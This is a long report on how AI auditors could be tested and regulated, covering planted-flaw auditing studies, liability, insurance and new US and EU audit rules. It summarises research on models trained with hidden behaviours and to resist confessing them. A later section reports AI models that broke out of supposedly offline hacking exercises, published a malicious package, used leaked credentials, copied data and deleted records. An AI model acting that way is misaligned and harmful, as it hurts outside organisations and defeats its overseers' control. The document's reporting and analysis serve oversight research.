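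The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned each model, made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, another AI wrote many varied openings, and the model being tested continued them as plain text instead of as a chat.

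Tools that examined the model's internals helped much less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and one tool, meant to push a model toward honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%. Some tools found useful evidence that the agent ignored or misread. An agent built on a newer model might well use them better. For now, the result suggests that the number of tools an auditor has is a poor measure of its ability.

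The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the flaw. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned the flaw from documents and received the weaker training against confessing it. On models that had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training, the best tools lost most of their advantage. Testing an auditor on only one kind of model would have produced a very misleading score, so the researchers had good reason to vary the method.

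### What a test could certify

An oversight body could use such models to test auditors. Suppose it plants 20 flaws and requires an auditor to find at least 14. The chance of passing follows from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in repeated independent attempts. The last column uses the earlier example, in which 10% of systems have a serious flaw and the false alarm rate is 10%.

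| True detection rate | Chance of finding at least 14 of 20 | Risk of a serious flaw after this auditor's pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5.8% |
| 60% | 25% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 61% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 91% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 1.2% |

The examination separates an 80% auditor from a 50% auditor well. It is much less reliable at excluding a 70% auditor, whose clean reports would leave a risk above the 3% tolerance. Raising the pass mark to 16 would cut that auditor's chance of passing to 24%, but it would also fail the 80% auditor 37% of the time. Using more flaws works better, because with 100 flaws and a pass mark of 75, the 80% auditor still passes 91% of the time and the 70% auditor only 16%. The body would also have to limit retakes, because a 50% auditor who sat the 20-flaw test five times would have a 26% chance of passing at least once.

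The test also needs systems that are sound. If the body added 20 of them and allowed up to four false alarms, an auditor with a 10% false alarm rate would stay within that limit 96% of the time, and one with a 40% rate would do so about 5% of the time.

A good score on planted flaws may still not carry over to real audits. People can plant only the kinds of flaws they have thought of, and the recent training used to plant them may leave traces that a natural flaw would not. If half of all real flaws are of unforeseen kinds, and an auditor who catches 80% of the familiar ones catches only 20% of these, the risk after a pass is 5.8%, not the 2.4% that the test score suggested. Planting more flaws would not reveal this, because the test would still leave out the unforeseen kinds.

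Auditors could also train for the test, since AuditBench's 14 behaviors are public. An auditor who knew the list could name any ten without looking at the model and be right 71% of the time, above the agent's best score of 58.0%. A real examination would need to use new, secret flaws each time and allow fewer guesses. Auditors may also work harder when they know they are being examined, much as models behave better when they suspect a test. To address this, a developer could submit a doctored model for what looks like a routine audit and tell only the oversight body.

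Testing auditors on deliberately flawed models requires an examiner who can train those models, keep them from escaping, and has no stake in which auditors pass. Developers have the skill to train them, but they could choose flaws that a favored auditor is good at finding. A government institute or the proposed oversight body would be a better examiner, with developers supplying models and computing power. Even then, the test would be better for excluding weak auditors than for proving that an auditor is good enough for a dangerous release.

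### Published track records

A record of real audits tests auditors on flaws that nobody designed, but it takes a long time to separate good auditors from bad ones. If only half of the missed flaws were ever discovered, the lax auditor's chance of a spotless record after ten passes would rise from 39% to 63%, and the strict auditor's from 78% to 89%.

Auditors could build a track record faster by making predictions that soon prove right or wrong. For example, an auditor might predict how often a filter will miss ransomware requests over the next month, and someone could then check the prediction against the company's logs. An auditor who predicts this well might still miss rare disasters, but repeated bad predictions would be a useful warning.

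Someone independent has to keep each auditor's track record, because an auditor can leave its failures off its own website. The record should name the people in charge of each audit, who may change firms and take their skills with them. Brundage and colleagues mention evidence from financial auditing that results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

### Legal liability

Courts can make auditors pay for careless reports, which in principle rewards good work without anyone having to measure quality in advance. Suppose one missed flaw in ten leads to a $50 million judgment against the auditor. If the auditor that catches 80% of flaws passes a system, there is a 2.4% risk that the system has a flaw, so the auditor can expect to pay $120,000 per pass. The auditor that catches 50% can expect to pay $290,000. The $170,000 difference would pay for a lot of extra testing.

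But most AI auditors do not have $50 million. If an auditor has only $5 million to lose, the expected bills fall to $12,000 and $29,000, and the incentive to do better work shrinks to $17,000. Large accounting firms have more to lose but less experience with AI. Requiring auditors to carry insurance would help, but the insurer would then need to know which auditors were good.

Brundage and colleagues warn that too much liability may lead auditors to refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an independent opinion is worth most. A developer might also sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. They recommend a "safe harbor", a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognized practice. They want it to be narrow enough that developer and auditor cannot both escape responsibility when something goes wrong. They are also wary of shielding developers from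 lawsuits in return for passing an audit, since a developer could then gain that protection through a shallow audit.

Lawsuits also come late. A court can consider only harm that has already happened and that a victim can trace to a particular system, and it may take years to decide whether the auditor was careless. Models last for months, so the verdict may concern methods that nobody uses any more.

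### Insurers and AIUC-1

Insurers can react sooner, because they set a price before anything goes wrong. An insurer that covers many businesses can compare claims by which auditor passed the system, and charge less when the auditor has a good record. Among 500 systems passed by each of the auditors above, it could expect about 12 flawed ones from the strict auditor and 45 from the lax one. It would soon notice this difference if every flaw led to a claim.

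This works best where there are many separate systems, such as customer-service agents at different companies. If all 500 ran on the same model, one flaw could produce hundreds of claims at once, and the insurer would learn little about the auditors from them. There are too few frontier developers for such comparisons. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be more useful for everyday risks from using AI than for the uncertain dangers of developing frontier models. They want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI from existing policies. Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurer that would probably benefit if more businesses had to buy specialized cover.

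AIUC has also made a commercial attempt at a common standard with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, now pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination in which accountants check how a service provider protects its customers' data. Desai describes the pairing as established assurance work plus technical testing, which testers repeat every quarter as risks change.

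It makes sense to combine accountants with technical testers. Accountants know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, technical testers know how to make an agent misbehave, and few firms do both well. A shared standard would also let a buyer compare two suppliers' reports. But a new way to attack an agent could go untested for up to three months. And because the standard covers agents that businesses deploy, it does not replace an audit of the company that trained the underlying model.

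Everyone selling the package gains from its success. The AICPA's members charge for SOC 2 examinations, and Desai's company sells AI assurance. AIUC has a good reason to keep the standard high, because as an insurer it loses money if it covers agents whose certificates prove worthless. But it also owns the standard and wants many companies to adopt it, which could lead it to make certification easier. Desai concedes that better methods cannot guarantee credible results unless the assessors are competent and independent. The most convincing evidence for AIUC-1 would be data showing that certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones, collected by someone who sells neither certificates nor insurance.

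### Who would check the checker

Any body that oversees auditors can become lenient too, and secrecy makes this hard to detect. The law keeps the PCAOB's draft findings, the firms' objections and any review by the SEC confidential. The public therefore cannot tell whether the board removed findings from this year's reports, and the board may be unable to prove that it didn't.

Kramer points out that the directors who supervise a company's audit can ask the audit firm how its draft inspection report differed from the published one, and that the firm is free to answer. He adds that Congress could demand the documents. He also wants confirmation that officials who used to work for EY took no part in decisions about EY's report. An AI oversight body could avoid some of these doubts by publishing, with each final report, how many draft findings it had dropped or softened and why. It could withhold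 details that would help an attacker.

Letting people who distrust an overseer repeat its work would be more useful than adding a second overseer, which would itself need checking. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and automated auditor, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun the tests. An oversight body could likewise release old examinations once it had retired the questions. If the flawed models were too dangerous to release, another government's institute could mark the answers again.

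Someone outside the inspection body could test the inspectors too, by secretly adding ten audit files with known defects to the ones they review each year and publishing how many they caught. If they caught only three, a low deficiency rate in their reports would be no reason to trust the auditors.

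## What current laws and agreements require of AI auditors

Nobody routinely tests AI auditors in any of these ways yet, but governments have begun to create demand for their work. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028. California has passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on auditors' qualifications and conduct. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to using external evaluators.

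| | Who faces an audit | Against what | Who may do it | What becomes public | Start | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | One section of the Act, including the developer's own safety framework | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A summary and a redacted report | January 2028 | The state can seek penalties for violations |
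| California SB 813 | Volunteers | Standards that a state agency will identify | Auditors that the state designates | The designation criteria | Criteria due by January 2028 | A court may consider the audit as evidence |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody has to have one | California law | Registered auditors | The auditor's registration details | January 2029 | No new penalty for the company |
| White House accord | Six signatories | The company's own controls | Not defined | No pledge to publish the report | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | A board committee reviews the response |
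| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Those risks | Qualified external evaluators | A summary, where necessary | August 2025 | The developer must reconsider whether the risk is acceptable |

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed on July 6, 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have similar transparency laws for frontier developers, but neither requires an audit, according to the law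 firm Cooley.

The text of the Illinois Act limits the audit to Section 10, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the whole Act. Section 10 requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, so the auditor does not have to check it directly. However, the framework must describe how the developer responds to incidents, and an auditor would need to check that the developer responds that way.

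The developer writes its own framework and chooses the capability thresholds in it. The Act sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer could get an excellent audit by faithfully following a weak framework. The auditor looks for broken promises, so a serious flaw in a model would count only if the developer had promised to prevent, look for or disclose it.

Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk of certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. To check compliance, an auditor would have to examine whether the developer's claims about its models are true, much as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. An auditor who did this would be likely to notice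 a dangerous model. An auditor in a hurry might only confirm that the required documents exist, and would probably miss the danger but could still say they had checked compliance with Section 10.

The Illinois audit does not have to come before a release. A developer that launches a model every three months would release about four between audits. The audit can give people more confidence in a company's procedures, but it will often come too early or too late to help them judge a particular model. By contrast, Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes, according to Cooley.

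### Who may audit in Illinois

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. In accounting, generally accepted auditing standards cover how to plan, carry out and document an examination of financial statements. They don't help an auditor decide how long to spend trying to get past a chatbot's filters, and AI has no agreed auditing standard of its own. The state also doesn't approve auditors in advance, so in practice the developer decides whether a firm is competent.

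The Act bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire someone else the following year. The Gujarat experiment improved audits partly by taking those powers away from the plants. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract or METR's free use of models would.

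The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published under the Act. The developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and restrict what they copy or write down. The Act does not specify whether "materials" include the model itself. An auditor who gets only documents can check that a test took place but can't repeat it.

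### The meaning of "substantially complied"

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, but the Illinois General Assembly did not define the phrase. In American law it usually means meeting the essential requirements despite minor departures. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run ten tests before each release, then launches four models in a year. It completes 39 of the 40 tests on time and runs the other, on biological weapons, a week after launch. One auditor could find substantial compliance because nearly all the tests were on time, while another could disagree because the late test was the most important.

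The report must also describe and explain any "material deviations", which should let readers of the full version see what the auditor excused. But the Act doesn't define "material" either, so an auditor who considers the late test trivial could leave it out. The first few reports may settle what both terms mean in practice, in which case lenient early auditors would make it harder for later ones to be strict.

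Other required parts of the report are more useful for judging the auditor. The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, explain the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor examined, and list the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must also sign it, a practice that seems to have improved financial audits.

### What Illinois will publish and punish

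Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a short summary of the findings on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

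State officials may see no more of an audit report than the public does. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted report. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, since the act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so a copy should exist if the attorney general seeks it in court.

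A developer faces no penalty for an unfavorable audit itself, but the audit may reveal that the developer broke its own framework or misled the public, and the attorney general can sue over either. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An AAL-2 audit would probably cost at least $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than it had saved. The damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the penalty.

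The Act doesn't penalize auditors for careless work. Developers have more to fear from a careful auditor than a careless one, because an audit report can become evidence against them. Cooley warns clients that reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. The advice is sensible for a company, but it could also lead staff to put less in writing for auditors to find.

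### California: designated and registered auditors

California's laws regulate auditors but let companies decide whether to have an audit. *SB 813* (final text, GovBuddy, 2026) creates independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors that the state has designated as experts in assessing AI risk. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish the application requirements and designation criteria for IVOs.

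Applicants will have to show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider at least their ability to assess risks, their technical staff, how they handle conflicts of interest, and whether they are free from control by the companies they assess. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for instance after misrepresentations, poor record-keeping or cybersecurity lapses.

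Each IVO will report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. It doesn't have to report how many flaws it found, or how many it later turned out to have missed.

The sponsor of California's law calls its scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Companies do not need an audit to develop or release a model in California, but the risk of a lawsuit is one reason to get one. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

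An early draft offered developers much more legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's changes, shows that courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A certificate from a lenient certifier would then have helped the developer in court about as much as one from a strict certifier. Under the final law, the injured person's lawyers can argue that the audit was shallow, so a thorough audit should be more valuable to the developer.

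An earlier version of the bill would have had a state commission publish minimum and advanced standards for audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators also dropped that plan, and the agency will look for suitable existing standards instead. It must hear from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the systems well, but their employers would benefit from undemanding standards.

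The companion law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), sets up a public registry. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor would probably have to register to check whether a developer was following the safety framework that California already requires, but probably not to test a model's hacking ability for an insurer.

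Registering will be fairly easy. An auditor must supply its name, any certifications, its operating procedure, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. If it claims that its methods are accurate or reliable, it must describe the basis for the claim. This is the closest either California law comes to requiring a detection rate, and an auditor can avoid the requirement by not making the claim.

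The rules of conduct are stricter. Auditors may not examine their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's safeguards could not audit them. They may not assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months, and nobody may negotiate for a job there while working on the audit. An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from joining the developer for a year after the audit, but the final law lets them start the next day.

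An auditor must tell the company what it could not assess and where it lacked enough access, and must keep its evidence for at least 10 years. The law does not require anyone to publish the report. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board, not the agency, investigates them. The board has long disciplined accountants but may know little about language models.

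### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that asks companies to monitor risks and have outside auditors or evaluators check that their internal controls work. An internal team is supposed to deal with the problems they find, and an independent board committee should oversee the response.

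The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, whose chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. An auditor hired on time could therefore spend its first month without finished standards to audit against.

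Desai's objection that the accord doesn't define a qualified auditor extends to independence and conflicts of interest. She writes that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor", and that one of them might hire the firm that helped design its controls. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent reviews of the assessors' work. Her firm would probably do well under such rules. The December commitments include none of them, nor do they include a promise to publish the auditor's findings.

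Two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, already have outside evaluators on their premises. These evaluators might count towards the pledge, since the accord allows evaluators as well as auditors, though one of them, METR, takes no money from AI companies and so could not be "hired" in the ordinary sense. The other companies may struggle to arrange anything similar by the end of the month. METR and Apollo have each assigned six people to a single developer, and six such teams would need 36 people, about twice Apollo's staff.

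The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses the deadline faces no legal penalty. The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to testing these models themselves and having independent external evaluators test them too.

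A developer does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It therefore gets no credit in the deployment formula for an audit that did not happen, which is the right principle. But the developer judges both the candidates and the uncertainty, so a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could set its requirements too high for anyone to meet.

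Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, technical skill in testing models, and adequate information security. In a report to the EU's AI Office, the developer must explain why it chose its evaluators or why it used none. An official can therefore question a poor choice, which is not possible in advance under the Illinois law. The public may see only a summary of the report. A poor test result does not automatically block a release, but the Commission can fine a developer that breaches its duties under the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% would be $300 million, 100 times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

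The Code covers evaluations of models, whereas the Illinois law covers a company's compliance, so a developer subject to both may need one team to attack its model and another to check its records.

### Virginia and Congress

Virginia has so far only ordered a study of licensing, in HB 797. DLA Piper, which cites the law as SB 384, says the study is to evaluate the feasibility and impact of a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs).

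Two federal proposals differ on whether AI auditors would need a license. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would have the federal government license and oversee the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that large developers hire to audit them. A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would not require evaluators to be licensed. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought Anthropic's bill was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

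Licensing would let the government exclude bad auditors and revoke the licenses of those who became careless. It could also slow the growth of a very small field, especially if officials required years of experience that hardly anyone has. Without licenses, new auditors could start sooner, but someone would need to check their work afterwards. Otherwise, developers could hire the most lenient ones.

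A federal law could also replace the state rules. Anthropic's bill would have overridden some of them, though the company said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Illinois lets a developer follow federal rules instead of its own if state officials find that the federal rules meet several conditions, including that they require audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify while it remains voluntary.

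### Which rules would make auditors better

Illinois and the White House accord mainly create demand for audits. Over several years, the revenue from that demand could pay for training more auditors and developing better methods. At first, though, the added demand could lower the average quality of audits. In the earlier example, a strict auditor and a lax one each examined half of the systems, and the risk after a pass from an unnamed auditor was 5.8%. If demand grew so fast that the strict auditor could examine only a quarter of the systems, that risk would rise to 7.4%, even if no developer sought a lenient auditor.

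Illinois and California both ban audit fees that depend on results. This removes only the most obvious incentive to be lenient, because an auditor on a flat fee still wants next year's contract. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law. It could have appointed auditors itself and paid them through a similar charge, but it left both tasks to the developers.

Publishing reports in Illinois may do more, because customers and rival auditors will be able to compare methods and see who signed each report. Heavy redactions would make comparison much harder. Under New York City's law on hiring tools, reports were scattered across employers' websites and sometimes disappeared. Illinois officials will receive a copy of every report and could keep them in one place, although the law does not require them to.

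California's designation scheme could do the most to exclude weak auditors, because the agency has not yet written the criteria. The agency could test applicants by having them search for planted flaws, and reject those who find too few. But the law directs it to follow existing professional standards where practicable, and those deal mostly with staff, procedures and records. If the agency took the easier course and relied on those standards alone, it would designate well-organized auditors, some of whom might be poor at finding flaws.

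Illinois requires audits from January 1, 2028, the same day California's designation criteria are due and a year before California's registry opens. The first Illinois auditors may therefore start work before any state has checked their qualifications. A firm could later offer its California designation as proof of the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires, but developers in Illinois could still hire a firm without that designation.

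## How auditing compares with self-assessment and government testing

Under most of these rules, the developer hires the auditor and then decides for itself whether to release the model. Governments could instead trust developers to assess themselves, or have government staff test the models. All three arrangements exist in some form, and the table compares what each typically offers today.

| | The developer's own assessors | A private auditor | A government tester |
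|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Full access from the start of training | What the contract allows | What the developer agrees to share or the law requires |
| Independence | None from the developer | Depends on who chooses and pays | Independent of the developer but exposed to politics |
| Expertise and pay | The best-paid specialists | Small expert teams, usually on lower pay | Public-sector pay and slow hiring, but help from security agencies |
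| Speed | Hours to days | Weeks to months | Days for an existing test, months to build a new one |
| Classified threat information | What officials choose to share | Usually none | Yes |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, if managers agree | None of its own | Sometimes, by law |
| Public accountability | Publishes what it likes, within the law | A report, often with redactions | Legislators, courts and voters, unless secrecy gets in the way |
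| If the assessor is wrong | The developer may pay for the harm | It may lose clients or a lawsuit | Officials face criticism but seldom pay |

Some of these differences come from the law and could change. For instance, a legislature could forbid release without a clean audit or require a government laboratory to publish its tests. Other differences are harder to remove because the developer will always know about a new model first, and intelligence agencies will not brief every audit firm on who is trying to build a biological weapon.

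The last row matters because what an assessor stands to lose from a mistake affects how careful it is. Victims can sue a developer and perhaps its auditor, but suing a government is harder. In 1984 the US Supreme Court rejected claims that federal officials had been negligent in certifying aircraft that later caught fire.

### What a developer can find out about itself

A developer's staff can test a model during training, read all of its logs and quickly stop a launch. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, wants more outside scrutiny of AI, but CDT (2025) acknowledges that such access can make self-assessment thorough and leave records for outsiders to examine later.

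Anthropic, for example, investigated four break-ins in which its models entered real organizations' systems during hacking exercises that should have been offline. In the worst case, Anthropic reported in September, Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It first looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and when that failed, it found a free email service instead. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

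In July Anthropic had described the first three break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the episode and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real network made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation and concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Few outsiders could have run this experiment, because it requires both the model and the full transcript. The correction also made Anthropic's model look worse, which is good evidence that a self-assessment can be candid.

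Anthropic had full access but did not look sooner. The fourth break-in happened in January, and the company found it seven months later. Anthropic announced the first three on July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. None of its hacking exercises had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

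A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised Anthropic and OpenAI for their disclosures but objected that the companies also decide which failures matter and what the public hears about them. A company that never searches its logs has nothing to disclose and may look safer than one that does. Anthropic's disclosures therefore don't show how many break-ins its competitors have had. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal auditing easily becomes safety-washing. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four break-ins. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information.

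### When a regulator relies on the manufacturer

A government can also let a manufacturer check its own product on the government's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed approved employees of aircraft makers to do much of the certification work. These employees know the aircraft, and the agency has too few engineers to examine everything itself.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this system. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that MCAS could eventually move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, while the safety analysis Boeing had sent to the FAA still gave a limit of 0.6 degrees. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two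 flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The employees who did the FAA's work also depended on Boeing for their careers. In a company survey that a US House committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential "undue pressure". In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over these employees.

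Delegation had coincided with decades of improving air safety, so the MAX does not prove that delegation always fails. But a regulator needs enough engineers of its own to recognize which changes matter. Stein and colleagues count aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved in auditing, yet the FAA did not understand a critical piece of the MAX's software. A government AI laboratory could make the same mistake if it accepted a developer's tests of an early version of a model and the developer then gave the model new tools.

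### What a government laboratory can do

Britain has shown that a government can build expertise. Britain's AISI opened in 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in.

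The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a test network with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

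Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of GPT-6.2 Astra's ability. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of achieving them. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 12 runs would cost roughly $2,000, far less than five months of specialists' work.

The test is less useful for deciding whether to release the model. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore indicates what a thief with the model's weights, or a customer who had defeated the filters, might do to a similar network. AISI tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched the model soon afterwards. AISI's results became public on December 1, after OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for hacking ability, so the published findings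 supported the company's existing judgment.

Private testers can do similar work. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, also found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, using different exercises. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17% to 39%, though neither model solved any in the top tier. The two assessors' agreement is more convincing than either result alone because a mistake in one set of exercises would be unlikely to appear in the other.

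Private and government testers both had accidents in the summer of 2026 that involved errors in their test setups. OpenAI disclosed that a configuration error in exercises run by Irregular, a private tester, had let models reach the public internet. AISI, a government tester, had deliberately given its models internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that errors in AISI's setup sometimes made a task appear to have no permitted solution. These errors do not fully explain the models' behavior, since one model misbehaved in some runs even when it had the instructions it needed.

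Few governments could copy AISI quickly. Based on the size of the industry in 2024, Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of staff for AI auditing, with up to a dozen auditors examining a single threat. They note that technical specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. The US government created a "Tech Force" in December 2025 to recruit technical talent, but it had taken on just 10 people by late May, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

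### Secret tests and the power to stop a release

The American government has tried to get early access to models without formally licensing them. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 encourages developers to give the government access for 30 days before a public release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Defense One reports that the order forbids agencies to require licenses or advance clearance, and that officials will use classified benchmarks to decide which models the framework covers. The National Security Agency formally decides whether a model is covered.

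Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in only four days, but it is far too short to build a test like Zero Energy. The government would therefore need to prepare for a new danger before the model that poses it arrives.

Government testing draws on knowledge that private auditors lack. An intelligence agency may know which software an enemy plans to attack, or which step in making a pathogen a particular group has failed to master. A model that helps with that step could be much more dangerous than its score on a general biology test suggests. Revealing the agency's test could reveal what it knows, which is a good reason to keep some of the test secret.

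In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, urged the president to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might withhold some parts but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could harm smaller and open-source labs and let the big firms capture the process. Small developers cannot prepare for government testing if only their rivals have seen the rules. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

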